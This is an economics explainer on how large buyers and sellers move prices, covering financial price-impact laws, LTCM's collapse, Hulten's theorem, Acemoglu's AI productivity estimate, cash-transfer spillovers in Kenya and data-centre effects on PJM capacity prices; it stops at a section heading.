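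Real markets can also grow in ways that don't resemble replication. If the number of buyers rises from 10 to 1,000 and one of them still takes 40 per cent, that buyer faces the same elasticity of 0.95 as before. The economist Marek Weretka also points out that the usual informal argument, in which each trader is negligible, does not apply when there are few traders.

A producer with private information can also affect the price through what its trades reveal, even if it sells a modest quantity. *On Price-Taking Behavior in Asymmetric Information Economies* calls this an agent's informational size. When only a few producers have private information and prices reveal all of it, those producers have a reason to misrepresent what they know. Replicating the economy reduces each producer's informational size and weakens that reason. An actor's share of purchases can therefore understate its influence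 if others draw conclusions from what it does.

### How trades move prices in financial markets

Financial markets provide the best measurements of price impact, because exchanges record every trade. The standard theory comes from a 1985 model by the American economist Albert Kyle. One trader knows what a share is really worth, while others buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. Dealers see only the total of all the orders, and they set the price at their best estimate of the share's value given that total. In equilibrium the price moves in proportion to the total:

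price change = λ × net orders, where λ = σ_v ÷ (2σ_u)

Here σ_v is the dealers' uncertainty about the share's value, and σ_u is the typical size of the uninformed orders. If σ_v is $2 and σ_u is 100,000 shares, an order for 10,000 shares moves the price by 10 cents. If the informed trader knows that the share is worth $2 more than its price, the trader buys 100,000 shares, which raises the price by $1 on average and leaves a profit of $1 per share. An order for 200,000 would raise the price by $2 and leave no profit, so the trader limits the order, as a large buyer of electricity would.

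Impact in Kyle's model is proportional to the size of the trade, but measured impact is not. Traders usually split a large order into many small ones and carry them out over minutes or days. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis (2021)*, which looks at the stock market through the details of how people trade, notes that studies since the early 1980s have found that the impact of the whole order grows roughly with the square root of its size:

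impact = c × σ × √(Q ÷ V)

Q is the size of the whole order, V is the number of shares traded in a day, σ is the typical size of a day's price change, and c is a number around 1. If σ is 2 per cent and c is 0.84, an order worth 1 per cent of the day's trading moves the price by 0.17 per cent. An order four times as large moves it by 0.34 per cent, only twice as much.

The most thorough test, by Sato and Kanazawa (2024) in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They treated one trader's run of purchases or of sales as a single large order. They then measured the exponent, the power of Q with which impact grows, for 2,299 sets of data on heavily traded shares, counting a share twice if it was active both before and after the exchange upgraded its computers in 2015.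 The exponent averaged 0.489, while the square-root rule requires 0.5. The same method also gave 0.489 on simulated prices that obeyed the rule exactly, so the small shortfall probably comes from the method. The average for 1,293 individual traders was 0.493. Two well-known theories predict that the exponent should vary from share to share with the distribution of order sizes, but Sato and Kanazawa found no such relationship.

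Evidence from other markets is less detailed. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, studied Apple shares over 178 trading days and found that a square-root curve fitted much better than a straight line. The study covers only one share, and Vasaikar, an independent researcher, had to reconstruct the large orders from anonymous records. The estimate of c also fell from 0.69 to 0.34 after a correction for bias, so a forecast for Apple could be out by a factor of two even if the shape of the curve is right.

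Economists and physicists still disagree about the cause. In Kyle's model, a trade moves the price because it may carry information. *The "double" square-root law (2025)*, which also uses Tokyo data, argues for a mechanical cause. It finds that each small piece of a large order already follows the square-root rule if the market has time to absorb it, and that the impact of each piece then fades with the square root of elapsed time. If that is right, an actor moves the price even without special information and when nobody suspects otherwise.

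The square-root rule holds for orders that are a small part of the day's trading and that the trader completes at a moderate pace. Sato and Kanazawa expect impact to be proportional to size for the smallest trades. The rule gives the price change over the course of the order, while the elasticity formula gives the new equilibrium after a lasting change in demand. The square-root rule is therefore unsuitable for estimating how a factory that will buy power for twenty years affects the price.

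### Money flowing into the whole stock market

An investor who sells one company's shares can easily buy another's, so the price of a single share need not move far to attract buyers or sellers. The stock market as a whole has fewer close substitutes. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2020) estimates that $1 invested in the stock market raises its total value by about $5. *Discussion of In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Vayanos, 2020) restates this result in percentages, saying that flows equal to 1 per cent of the market's value raise that value by 5 per cent. The formula would give this result if the elasticities added up to 0.2.

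Gabaix and Koijen attribute the low elasticity to institutions' investment rules, such as a mandate to keep a fixed percentage of a fund in equities. Suppose one fund owns the entire stock market, worth $80, along with $20 of bonds, and must hold 80 per cent in shares. An outsider buys $1 of shares from it. The fund now has $21 in bonds and cash, so it must hold $84 in shares, and share prices have to rise until its remaining shares are worth that much. With the outsider's $1 of shares, the market is then worth $85, so the $1 purchase has raised its value by $5. A fund free to sell shares when they looked expensive would have sold more of them, and prices would have risen much less.

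The effect of money flows on prices is hard to measure because money also flows in on good news, which would raise prices anyway. Gabaix and Koijen addressed this with granular instrumental variables, a method that isolates changes in demand peculiar to a few very large investors and measures how prices move afterward. Their estimated multiplier of 5 depends on the assumption that these changes do not reflect news about the economy. In the 2021 version of the paper, they suggest that if markets are this inelastic, economists could explain many apparently random stock market movements by studying who moves money and why.

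### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment pool for institutions and wealthy people, that began trading in 1994. It looked for similar assets with different prices, bought the cheaper one, bet against the more expensive one, and waited for the gap to close. For example, the oil companies Royal Dutch and Shell split their combined income in a fixed ratio, but in 1997 Royal Dutch shares cost about 8 per cent more than that ratio implied. LTCM bet that this premium would shrink.

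Such gaps are small, so the fund borrowed heavily to make them worth pursuing. At the end of August 1998 it held over $125 billion in assets, more than 25 times the $4.8 billion of capital it had at the start of the year, according to the official American inquiry, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). In a few futures markets it held well over 10 per cent of all outstanding contracts.

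The fund's risk model drew on past prices. Over five years its positions had hardly moved together, with correlations of 0.1 or less (0 means no relation and 1 means moving in step). In *Arbitrage*, a chapter of a 2006 book for which he interviewed many of those involved, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie shows that the partners knew their own trades and those of similar firms would create some correlation. They used 0.3 to be safe. But they had no way to make prices in the model respond to trades the fund itself might have to make.

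On 17 August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt, and investors around the world sold risky assets to buy safe ones. LTCM lost $1.8 billion that month. Correlations between its positions jumped to about 0.7. The fund had thirteen major positions. If they were equally risky, a rise in correlation from 0.1 to 0.7 would double the risk of the whole portfolio, and a rise from the more cautious figure of 0.3 would multiply it by 1.4. Individual prices were also moving much further than before, which increased the risk again.

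LTCM now needed to sell, and its positions were too big to sell without driving prices down. Other traders expected it to sell anyway. On 2 September its founder, John Meriwether, wrote to investors about the losses, and the letter was on the internet within minutes. That day the price of hurricane bonds, which pay out according to storm damage, fell by 20 per cent because people knew that LTCM owned some, although the risk of hurricanes had not changed. LTCM's trading partners could also demand more collateral on the stock market options it had sold by valuing them in their own favour, and these valuations cost the fund about $1 billion. Late in September, fourteen banks and securities firms put in $3.6 billion and took 90 per cent of the fund.

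The President's Working Group on Financial Markets concluded that LTCM's models had underestimated both its risk and "the effect of their own positions in markets". MacKenzie thinks this was only part of the problem. The fund's success had led many banks and hedge funds to copy it, so together they held what he calls a "superportfolio" of overlapping trades. When some of them sold to limit their losses, prices moved against the rest, who then sold too.

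LTCM had assumed that wider gaps would attract new money from similar firms. In the price-impact formula, this meant assuming that other buyers' demand was highly elastic. For several weeks, many of them instead sold as prices fell, so their elasticity had the wrong sign.

MacKenzie supports this with a comparison of stock market options. LTCM had sold long-term options on the main American, British, French, Swiss and German share indices, but not on Japan's Nikkei 225. From early summer to September 1998, implied volatility (the size of future price swings that traders seem to expect, based on option prices) rose by 7.1 to 9.5 percentage points for the five indices and by 4.7 points for the Nikkei. A general flight to safety does not obviously explain the difference. He also points to September 2001, when investors again rushed into safe assets. Firms had perhaps a tenth as much money in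 such trades as in 1998, and LTCM's smaller successor, JWM Partners, had returns close to zero that month.

The argument is persuasive, but much of the price data came from JWM Partners and many of the interviews were with former LTCM partners, who had reason to prefer an explanation other than recklessness. The inquiry and MacKenzie agree that the selling itself moved prices, an effect the fund's risk model had left out.

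### Estimating impact in practice

Outside financial markets, an analyst usually starts with the elasticity formula. The buyer's share is easy to get wrong because it depends on drawing the market's boundary correctly. A data centre may use a tiny share of a country's electricity but a large share of what the local grid can deliver. Similarly, LTCM's futures positions were large relative to all outstanding contracts and even larger relative to a day's trading, which is the better measure for a fund that must sell within a week.

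The elasticities have to match the period being studied, as in Marshall's fish example. If the formula's denominator is 0.8 in the long run and 0.2 in the short run, an analyst who uses the long-run figure for next winter will estimate a price rise only a quarter of its true size.

Past events can help check both numbers. The announcement that the Tiwai Point smelter, which accounted for 13 per cent of demand, would close lowered futures prices by 18 to 25 per cent. With s at 0.13 and x at −1, the formula's denominator must be between 0.52 and 0.72. A new buyer that added 5 per cent to demand would then raise prices by roughly 7 to 10 per cent. This estimate is rough because traders may have half expected the closure, in which case its full effect was larger. A new buyer may also affect prices differently from a departing one, because the power stations that supplied a smelter remain after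 it leaves, whereas a newcomer may have to wait for someone to build more.

Events exaggerate an actor's impact when something else pushes the price the same way, as low hydro lakes did in New Zealand in January 2021. Ordinary trading data can understate it. If a buyer stocks up whenever the price is low, its large purchases will coincide with low prices, and a simple comparison would suggest that its buying lowers the price. The analyst needs purchases that changed for reasons unrelated to the price, such as a fire at the buyer's plant.

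For shares and other traded assets, the usual mistake is to scale up the price impact in proportion to order size. In the earlier example, an order worth 1 per cent of a day's trading moved the price by 0.17 per cent. For an order of 16 per cent, proportional scaling gives 2.7 per cent, while the square-root rule gives 0.67 per cent. An analyst who measured the large order first and scaled down would wrongly conclude that small orders barely move the price.

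Finally, the analyst has to decide whose share of demand to use. A firm with 2 per cent of demand, in a market where both elasticities are 0.5, can expect the price to fall by about 2 per cent if it stops buying. If nine other firms of the same size follow the same strategy and stop too, the price falls by about 22 per cent.

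## Following the effects into other markets

The elasticity formula gives the price change in the market where a large actor buys or sells. Tracing this change through the whole economy with the two-market equations would require the strength of the link from every market to every other, which means 9,900 links for only 100 markets. Economists have a shortcut for the effect on total output that needs only one number per sector. It assumes that changes are small and that everyone is a price taker, so it becomes unreliable as actors and shocks grow.

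### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the American economist Charles Hulten worked out how a productivity change in one sector affects the productivity of the whole economy, meaning its output relative to all the labour and capital it uses. His theorem needs only the sector's sales and GDP:

change in the economy's productivity = λ × change in the sector's productivity, where λ = the sector's sales ÷ GDP

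The ratio of a sector's sales to GDP, λ, is called the sector's Domar weight. If bakers' sales equal 5 per cent of GDP, and bakers learn to make 1 per cent more bread from the same flour, ovens and hours of work, the economy's productivity rises by 0.05 per cent.

The extra bread may lower the price of rice and send some bakers into other trades, but the formula leaves out these effects. When everyone takes prices as given, a worker's last hour is worth the same in every trade, and so is the last sack of flour in every use. Moving a few hours or sacks between uses therefore produces no net gain or loss. The total gain is just the value of the extra bread to buyers, which its price measures.

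The weights usually add up to more than 1, because some firms' products are other firms' inputs. Suppose farmers sell $40 of wheat to bakers, who sell $100 of bread to households. GDP is $100, so the weights are 0.4 for farming and 1 for baking. If both industries become 1 per cent more productive, output rises by 1.4 per cent, since the bakers have more wheat and also make more bread from each sack.

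The formula gives only the total. In Bradford's example the gains and losses across all the cities nearly cancelled, yet the owners of capital lost an amount equal to the whole tax.

The theorem also fails when firms have market power. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee 2025) describes evidence from Belgian manufacturers. When a manufacturer lost 1 per cent of its suppliers, its cost per unit rose by about 0.3 per cent, and when it gained 1 per cent, the cost fell by about as much. Under perfect competition both effects would be zero, because each supplier would charge what its product was worth to the customer at the margin. Baqaee and his co-authors calculate that supplier turnover, which standard growth accounting based on Hulten's theorem leaves out, can plausibly account for about half of Belgium's productivity growth between 2002 and 2018.

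### When a sector's weight changes

Walmart and electricity production each have sales of roughly 4 per cent of American GDP, so Hulten's theorem predicts the same loss of GDP from a given fall in productivity at either. Most people would expect losing a large part of the electricity supply to be far worse. Baqaee and Farhi (2019) show in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* that they are right about large shocks, and that the difference comes from changes in λ, the ratio of sales to GDP.

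When electricity becomes scarce, users cannot easily replace it, so its price rises by a larger percentage than the quantity falls. Spending on electricity then takes a larger share of GDP, and each further loss of supply costs more than the one before. If Walmart becomes less productive, its customers can go elsewhere and its share shrinks. Let d be the fall in the sector's productivity and g the amount by which its weight rises for each unit of d. The loss to the economy is then approximately

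loss = λ × d + ½ × g × d²

Both d and the loss are in log points, or changes in natural logarithms. A change of 0.01 is about 1 per cent, and a fall of 0.5 leaves productivity at 61 per cent of its old level. If productivity falls by 0.5 in a sector with λ at 0.05 and g at 0.1, the sector's weight rises from 0.05 to 0.10. Its average weight over the fall is 0.075, so the loss is 0.075 times 0.5, or about 3.75 per cent. Hulten's theorem gives 2.5 per cent.

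| Fall in the sector's productivity (log points) | Loss by Hulten's theorem | Loss with the changing weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05% | 0.0505% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.55% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 3.75% |

For productivity gains, the correction makes the effect smaller. If the same sector's productivity rises by 0.5, its weight falls from 0.05 to zero as productivity rises, and the economy gains 1.25 per cent instead of 2.5. Large losses in a sector that others depend on therefore reduce output by more than the theorem implies, while large gains there raise it by less. In Baqaee and Farhi's simulations of the American economy, random shocks to industries lowered average output for this reason, even though good and bad shocks were equally likely.

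The value of g depends on how easily buyers can switch. In the simplest economy that Baqaee and Farhi study, households buy every good directly from its producer and workers cannot change industry. There

g = λ × (1 − λ) × (1/θ − 1)

The elasticity of substitution, θ, is the percentage by which buyers shift their relative purchases when relative prices change by 1 per cent. The value of 0.1 in the worked example corresponds to a θ of about 0.32, which means that buyers find the good hard to replace. If θ is 1, g is zero and Hulten's theorem holds for shocks of any size. Many economic models set θ to 1 because it makes the mathematics easy, but this assumption rules out the effect.

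The loss also depends on the length of time being studied, as in Marshall's fish market. If workers have time to move freely into the damaged industry, the last factor in the formula becomes 1 − θ. With θ still at 0.32, g falls to about 0.03 and the loss from the same shock falls from 3.75 to 2.9 per cent.

The effect of a large actor also depends on whether it is a sector or a firm. Baqaee and Farhi note that sectors tend to complement each other, while firms within a sector tend to be substitutes. A strike at one carmaker sends buyers to its rivals, so the economy loses less than the carmaker's weight would imply. If every carmaker stops at once, or a supplier they all depend on stops, buyers have no rival to switch to.

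### The oil shocks of the 1970s

OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, began cutting production in 1973, which raised the price of crude oil from $3.50 a barrel in 1972 to $11 in 1974. Further cuts and the Iranian revolution raised it to a peak of $37 in 1980. World spending on crude oil rose from 1.8 per cent of GDP in 1972 to 7.6 per cent in 1979, and was back at its 1972 level by 1986.

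Baqaee and Farhi used these shares as weights to estimate the loss of world output. They compared the growth of oil production with its long-run trend and found a cumulative shortfall of 13 per cent between 1973 and 1980. With the 1972 weight, the loss is 1.8 per cent of 13 per cent, or 0.23 per cent of world output. With the average of the two weights, 4.7 per cent, it is 0.61 per cent, so the correction multiplies the estimated loss by 2.6.

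The multiple is more reliable than the loss because it doesn't depend on the size of the production shortfall, which the authors admit is open to dispute. A 2017 draft of *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* put the loss at 0.7 per cent of world GDP before the correction and 2.4 per cent after it, about four times the published figure. The draft's multiple, 3.4, was also higher than the published one, but only somewhat. Both versions leave out the banking and consumer-demand effects that economists usually blame for the recessions of the 1970s, so the true damage was probably larger.

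An analyst can use this method only after the event, because it uses the new weight. A forecast made in 1972 would have required an estimate of how far oil's share of spending would rise. That share and the price of oil both depend on how easily users can switch away from oil, so the analyst would have to estimate this to predict either one.

### Firms too large to average out

Hulten's theorem can also show how much one company matters to a country. For a long time economists thought that one company hardly mattered. If an economy has a million equal firms, and each firm's output varies independently by 12 per cent a year, good and bad years mostly cancel. Total output then varies by 12 per cent divided by the square root of a million, or 0.012 per cent. Actual economies vary by about 1 per cent a year, so economists reasoned that the cause had to be something that affected many firms together,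 such as interest rates or the price of oil.

Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, showed that this reasoning fails because firms are so unequal in size. In the United States, the number of firms above a given size roughly halves each time that size doubles, so a few enormous firms account for a large part of all sales however many small ones there are. If the number of firms grows from a million to 100 million under this distribution, the variation caused by individual firms falls by only about a quarter, compared with nine-tenths if all firms were the same size.

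The size of the effect depends on the sales herfindahl, h, which Gabaix defines as the square root of the sum of the firms' squared weights:

variation in the economy = variation in one firm × h

A single firm with sales of 5 per cent of GDP is enough to bring h to 5 per cent. Gabaix put h at 5.3 per cent for the United States in 2008. If firms' productivity varies by 12 per cent a year, the economy's productivity then varies by 0.63 per cent, more than fifty times the figure for firms of equal size. The usual responses of investment and working hours could raise the variation in GDP to about 1.7 per cent, roughly the size of actual business cycles.

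He then tested the idea on American data from 1952 to 2008. Sales of the 100 largest firms averaged 29 per cent of GDP. For each of these firms, excluding oil, energy and finance, he measured how much faster or slower its sales per worker grew than the average for the group, and multiplied the difference by the firm's weight. The sum of these numbers explained about a third of the year-to-year variation in GDP growth. The share ranged from a quarter to nearly a half, depending on how he allowed for industry trends and delayed effects.

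Gabaix calls these results provisional. A large firm may do well in a given year because conditions in the wider economy favor it, and subtracting the average growth of other large firms removes this effect only if they all respond in a similar way. Fully separating the firm's effect on the economy from the economy's effect on the firm requires an outside event to exploit.

Later research has paid more attention to how shocks spread. *Firms, Destinations and Aggregate Fluctuations*, a study of French firms by Julian di Giovanni, Andrei Levchenko and Isabelle Mejean, found that firm-specific shocks contributed about as much to the variation in total sales as shocks common to a sector or country. Links between firms were about twice as important to the firm-specific contribution as the size of the largest firms. Big companies buy cleaning, logistics, software and advertising from smaller ones,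 and VoxEU's *Microeconomic shocks drive aggregate fluctuations in Europe* treats this spending as one way that shocks to the euro area's 100 biggest firms reach the rest of its economy.

Partial-equilibrium analysis of such a firm usually holds national income fixed. Suppose a firm with sales of 3 per cent of GDP becomes 10 per cent less productive. By Hulten's theorem, the economy loses 0.3 per cent of its output. This loss barely changes demand for the firm's products, so ignoring it hardly affects a forecast of the firm's sales. In an economy of $30 trillion, however, the loss is $90 billion a year.

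### The simple rule applied to AI

The best-known forecast of AI's economic effects, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025), applies Hulten's theorem. It treats the economy as a collection of tasks, some of which AI makes cheaper. The gain in productivity is the share of GDP that comes from those tasks, multiplied by the average cost saving on them. Early studies suggested that AI could help with about 20 per cent of tasks, and that firms could profitably automate about 23 per cent of those within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of the economy. With an average saving of a little over 14 per cent, productivity rises by at most 0.66 per cent over the decade.

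Acemoglu thinks even this estimate is probably too high. The early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. In harder tasks, such as diagnosing an unusual illness, success depends on context, and there may be no agreed measure of it to learn from. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to less than 0.53 per cent. The main estimate had already appeared in a 2024 working paper, so its inputs are older than one would expect from the publication date.

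The argument for the method is that it helps prevent overestimates. A tool that saves some workers an hour a day can seem revolutionary to them and still have little effect on GDP if their tasks are a small part of it. The method also shows what a more optimistic forecaster must assume. For the gain to be ten times as large, AI would have to cut costs by, say, 29 per cent in tasks that make up 23 per cent of the economy. A forecaster who expects this can defend each number separately.

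Most objections concern the formula's inputs. The savings come from experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation systems, and the formula applies them to a whole decade. The list of affected tasks also goes out of date quickly. A similar list from 2018 would probably have left out illustration and creative writing, which image and text generators could do a few years later.

Other objections concern what Acemoglu leaves out. The estimate counts savings on existing tasks that move from people to machines or that people do with AI's help. It excludes improvements to work that machines already do, such as detecting card fraud, though such improvements drove much of the growth from electricity and cheap steel. Acemoglu excludes them because he thinks generative AI affects different tasks from earlier automation. He also leaves new products and tasks out of the main figure, and warns that some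 of them, such as algorithms for manipulating people online, could raise GDP while making people worse off. Faster scientific research could matter more than all of these, but he considers large advances of that sort unlikely within ten years, a judgement that the theorem itself does not support.

Baqaee and Farhi's correction for large changes often lowers estimates of gains, which weakens the optimists' case. If AI makes some tasks very cheap and the economy still needs the others in roughly fixed proportions, the cheap tasks take a shrinking share of spending and further improvements to them matter less. Spending in America has shifted in a similar way before, towards industries where productivity grew slowly. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that productivity would have risen by about 87 per cent between 1948 and 2014 if each industry had kept its 1948 weight, but because of this shift it rose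 by 68 per cent. The correction raises the estimate only if the tasks that AI does well can replace the ones it does badly.

The figure of 0.66 per cent is a reasonable measure of what early generative AI could save on existing tasks, but a much weaker forecast for ten years, because the share of tasks and the savings are both likely to change. The theorem also requires everyone to be a price taker, which is a problem if a few companies supply most of the AI. A figure for total productivity would not show those companies' effect on the prices other people pay.

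### Trials in which the untreated are affected too

Most of the evidence so far relies on models. Experiments can test whether effects reach other people, but the usual design misses them. In a randomised trial, researchers give a treatment to randomly chosen people and compare them with the rest. This gives the right answer only if the treatment doesn't affect the rest. Partial-equilibrium analysis makes the same assumption about other markets.

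Suppose 200 people compete for 100 jobs, and without coaching half of them find work. If 100 of them are coached, 60 of the coached people find jobs, compared with 40 of the others. A trial comparing the two groups would show a gain of 20 percentage points, although the total number of people in work has not changed.

Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and their co-authors designed a French trial to detect this. Private agencies offered intensive help to young graduates who had been out of work for at least six months. The researchers randomly chose whether none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the eligible young people in each employment area would be offered help. They could then compare untreated jobseekers in areas where many people were offered help with similar jobseekers in areas where nobody was. After eight months, the young people who had been offered help were more likely to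 have a stable job than those who had not. But this advantage faded, and part of it came at the expense of other jobseekers, especially where jobs were scarce. The net benefit was very small. Although the programme was tiny compared with the French economy, it was large compared with the number of suitable vacancies in a weak local market.

Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar found a spillover in the opposite direction in India. The national rural employment scheme promises paid work on public projects to any rural household that asks for it, but officials often paid late or kept part of the money. The state of Andhra Pradesh introduced payment through biometric cards, and the researchers randomly chose which sub-districts would get the cards first. Each sub-district had tens of thousands of people, so most effects on the local labour market stayed within it. Earnings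 of households in the scheme rose by 14 per cent, and 86 per cent of the increase came from other work, mainly because private employers paid higher wages and hired more people.

Higher wages normally reduce hiring, so the increase in jobs needs an explanation. The researchers think that landowners had monopsony power, like the large buyer who cuts purchases to keep the price down. Once workers could rely on the scheme, landowners could no longer keep wages low by hiring fewer people, so they had less reason to limit hiring. A study of only the scheme's own payments would have missed most of the gain.

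### Cash transfers in Kenya

*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) describes the most detailed of these experiments, which the researchers ran with the charity GiveDirectly in Siaya County, western Kenya, between 2014 and 2017. GiveDirectly gave more than 10,500 poor households about $1,000 each, three-quarters of what such a household spent in a year. Households qualified if their house had a thatched roof, as about a third did. The study area contained 653 villages and about 300,000 people.

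The researchers first chose by lot which groups of neighbouring villages would receive many transfers and which would receive few. They then randomly selected two-thirds of the villages in each high-transfer group, and one-third in each low-transfer group, to receive money. As a result, the amount of money arriving nearby differed greatly, even between villages that received none.

In the peak twelve months, the money was worth about 16 per cent of annual GDP in the villages that received it, but less than 0.1 per cent of Kenya's. The charity was therefore a very large actor in these villages and a negligible one in Kenya as a whole.

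Eighteen months after the transfers began, recipients were spending about 13 per cent more than households in comparison villages, and so were their neighbours who had received nothing. Most of the neighbours' extra income came from wages, because recipients had spent their money at local shops and workshops, which then paid more to their workers. The neighbours had not sold assets or borrowed, and recipients had not given them noticeably more money. In total, each dollar of transfers added about $2.50 to the area's output.

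An ordinary trial, which simply compares villages with and without transfers, would have missed most of this. In that comparison, business revenue per household was about $30 lower in the villages that received money, with a margin of error several times as large. Once the researchers took account of transfers to nearby villages, they found that revenue had risen by $322 per household in villages with transfers and by $237 in those without, in dollars adjusted for Kenyan prices. Shoppers had spent the money across village boundaries, which raised revenue in both groups.

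Prices at local markets rose by an average of 0.1 per cent, although the researchers had expected that so much new money might simply push them up. This estimate comes from more than 320,000 price quotes for 70 products. Even when transfers near a market were at their peak, its prices rose by about 0.4 per cent, and the data rule out an average rise of much more than 1 per cent. Input prices changed more, although the estimates are imprecise. Hourly wages for people in households without transfers rose by $0.19 from a base of $0.70, or about 27 per cent, but the true increase could plausibly be much smaller. Land prices rose by an estimated 9 to 14 per cent, but this could be due to chance. Interest rates did not change.

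### Why prices barely moved

By the usual price-impact formula, a large increase in demand should raise prices noticeably. Even if demand for local goods in Siaya rose by only 5 per cent and prices rose by the full 1 per cent, the elasticities of supply and demand would have to add up to 5. In New Zealand's electricity market, the response to the smelter's announced closure implied a sum between 0.52 and 0.72.

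Egger and colleagues suggest that the Kenyan economy had a lot of idle capacity, though they describe this explanation as speculative. In the typical shop or workshop, the owner works alone, and the average business outside farming sees 1.9 customers an hour. A mill owner who spends most of the day waiting for people to bring grain can grind twice as much with little extra effort and no new machine. Idle capacity fits the finding that sales rose sharply while investment and working hours hardly changed.

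Goods could also have flowed in from elsewhere, so that local demand was too small to affect their price. Prices rose a little more in isolated markets, where goods are harder to bring in, which gives this some support. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because at least four-fifths of households' spending went on value produced locally.

Three of the economists behind the cash-transfer trial also worked on *Slack and Economic Development* (Walker, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which directly measures how fully firms in Kenyan towns and villages used their workers and equipment. Use was higher in larger firms, in firms with better access to customers, and where there was more local activity. The paper attributes this to the fact that many inputs come in whole units. A shop needs a shopkeeper whether it has two customers an hour or twenty. In the paper's model, a cash transfer raises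 output by meaningfully less in places with less idle capacity, such as cities.

Their model also shows that the original design, which compares areas with many and few transfers, misses any effect that all the areas share. If prices rose by 2 per cent where there were many transfers and by 1 per cent elsewhere, the comparison would show a rise of 1 per cent. Walker and colleagues find that these missing effects on income and inflation are not trivial, so the figure of 0.1 per cent probably understates the true rise in prices.

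Cash transfers elsewhere have had larger effects on some prices. Egger and colleagues cite a study in the Philippines that found price increases of 5 to 7 per cent for protein-rich foods, and one in Mexico that found increases mainly in remote villages. These results fit the idea that the effect depends on how easily sellers can get more of a good, although nobody has yet reconciled all the findings.

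A large injection of money can therefore leave prices almost unchanged, so an actor's size does not by itself determine its effect on prices. An actor that barely changes prices can still affect other people. In Siaya, the transfers affected households that did not receive them, through wages and sales.

Idle capacity also runs out. The mill owner can serve up to twice as many customers at the old price, but serving more would require a second mill. A forecast based on an elasticity of supply measured when the mill was half idle would then badly underestimate the rise in price. To make a forecast, the analyst needs to know how much unused capacity remains and how long it would take to build more.

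## Worked case: AI data centres, electricity and memory chips

The mills of Siaya had spare capacity to serve more customers, but a power grid keeps only a small reserve, and a memory-chip factory has almost none during a boom. AI companies have been buying large amounts of electricity to run their data centres (warehouses of computers that also handle much of the rest of the internet) and memory chips to fill them. This has affected people who buy neither AI nor computing services, through their electricity bills and laptop prices.

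### How PJM sets the price of capacity

PJM Interconnection operates the grid for 13 US states and Washington, D.C. Besides electricity, it buys capacity, which is a power station's promise to be available when demand peaks. PJM pays the station whether or not it runs. Large customers can also sell capacity by promising to cut their use on request.

PJM starts from a forecast of peak demand, about 166,000 megawatts for the year beginning in June 2028. It wants 20 per cent more generating capacity than that, or 199,000 megawatts, so that demand should exceed supply on only one day in ten years. It then counts each plant at less than its full capacity, to allow for the risk that the plant will not be running when needed, which lowers the target to 156,013 megawatts.

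In the auction, sellers name their prices and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first. It stops where the offers meet a demand curve it drew in advance, which sets a higher price when reserves are short. Every seller receives the same price, as in New Zealand's wholesale market, unless limits on the power lines force PJM to pay more in one area. Utilities and other electricity retailers cover the cost and pass it on, so a family in Ohio and a data centre in Virginia face the same price per megawatt.

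PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) shows that this price rose more than ninefold in a single auction and has stayed high since. The table's last column, the data-centre demand in PJM's forecasts, comes from the July edition of the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that watches PJM's markets for abuse and poor design.

| Year of supply | Price per megawatt-day | Capacity bought × price | Data-centre load in the forecast |
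|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 7,927 MW |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 11,993 MW |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 17,071 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 21,470 MW |

Data centres did not cause all of the first jump. In the same auction, PJM changed how it discounted plants, which by itself reduced the capacity it could count. In each of the next three auctions, the price hit a cap that PJM had agreed with the governor of Pennsylvania.

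### The auction with and without data centres

The monitor studies each auction by recalculating its results with something changed. Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part F* (2025), for example, varies the maximum and minimum price. To estimate the effect of data centres, the monitor removes their load from the peak forecast, recalculates the charges, and subtracts the result from the actual charges.

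For the July 2026 auction, the difference was $6.3 billion, or 38 per cent of the final bill of $16.4 billion. Over the last four auctions it was $29.4 billion, or 46 per cent of the total. Without data centres, customers would have faced charges of $10.1 billion for 2028/29, so data centres raised the charges for that year by 62 per cent.

Data centres make up about 13 per cent of the forecast peak, close to the Tiwai Point smelter's share of New Zealand's electricity. Their effect on the bill is much larger than their share because the higher price applies to everyone's capacity. If data centres pay in proportion to their share of the peak, they pay about $2.1 billion of the $16.4 billion. Other customers pay $14.3 billion instead of $10.1 billion, so they bear about $4.2 billion of the increase.

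Most of that money is a transfer to the owners of existing power stations. According to the monitor's August slides, also titled *Market Monitor Report* (2026), data centres added $10.48 per megawatt-hour through capacity charges in the first seven months of 2026, or 9 per cent of the wholesale cost of power. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9.40 more each month if its supplier passed on the full amount. Maryland's consumer advocate estimates $10 to $20 or more, though Phillips, who reports the figure in *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*, notes that its basis is unclear.

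The monitor's comparison removes every data centre, including those that have run for years. Of the 21,470 megawatts in the latest forecast, the monitor lists 16,436 as additional to the load already embedded in PJM's figures. The $6.3 billion is therefore the effect of all data centres, old and new, and the effect of the new ones alone would be smaller.

### What the price cap hides

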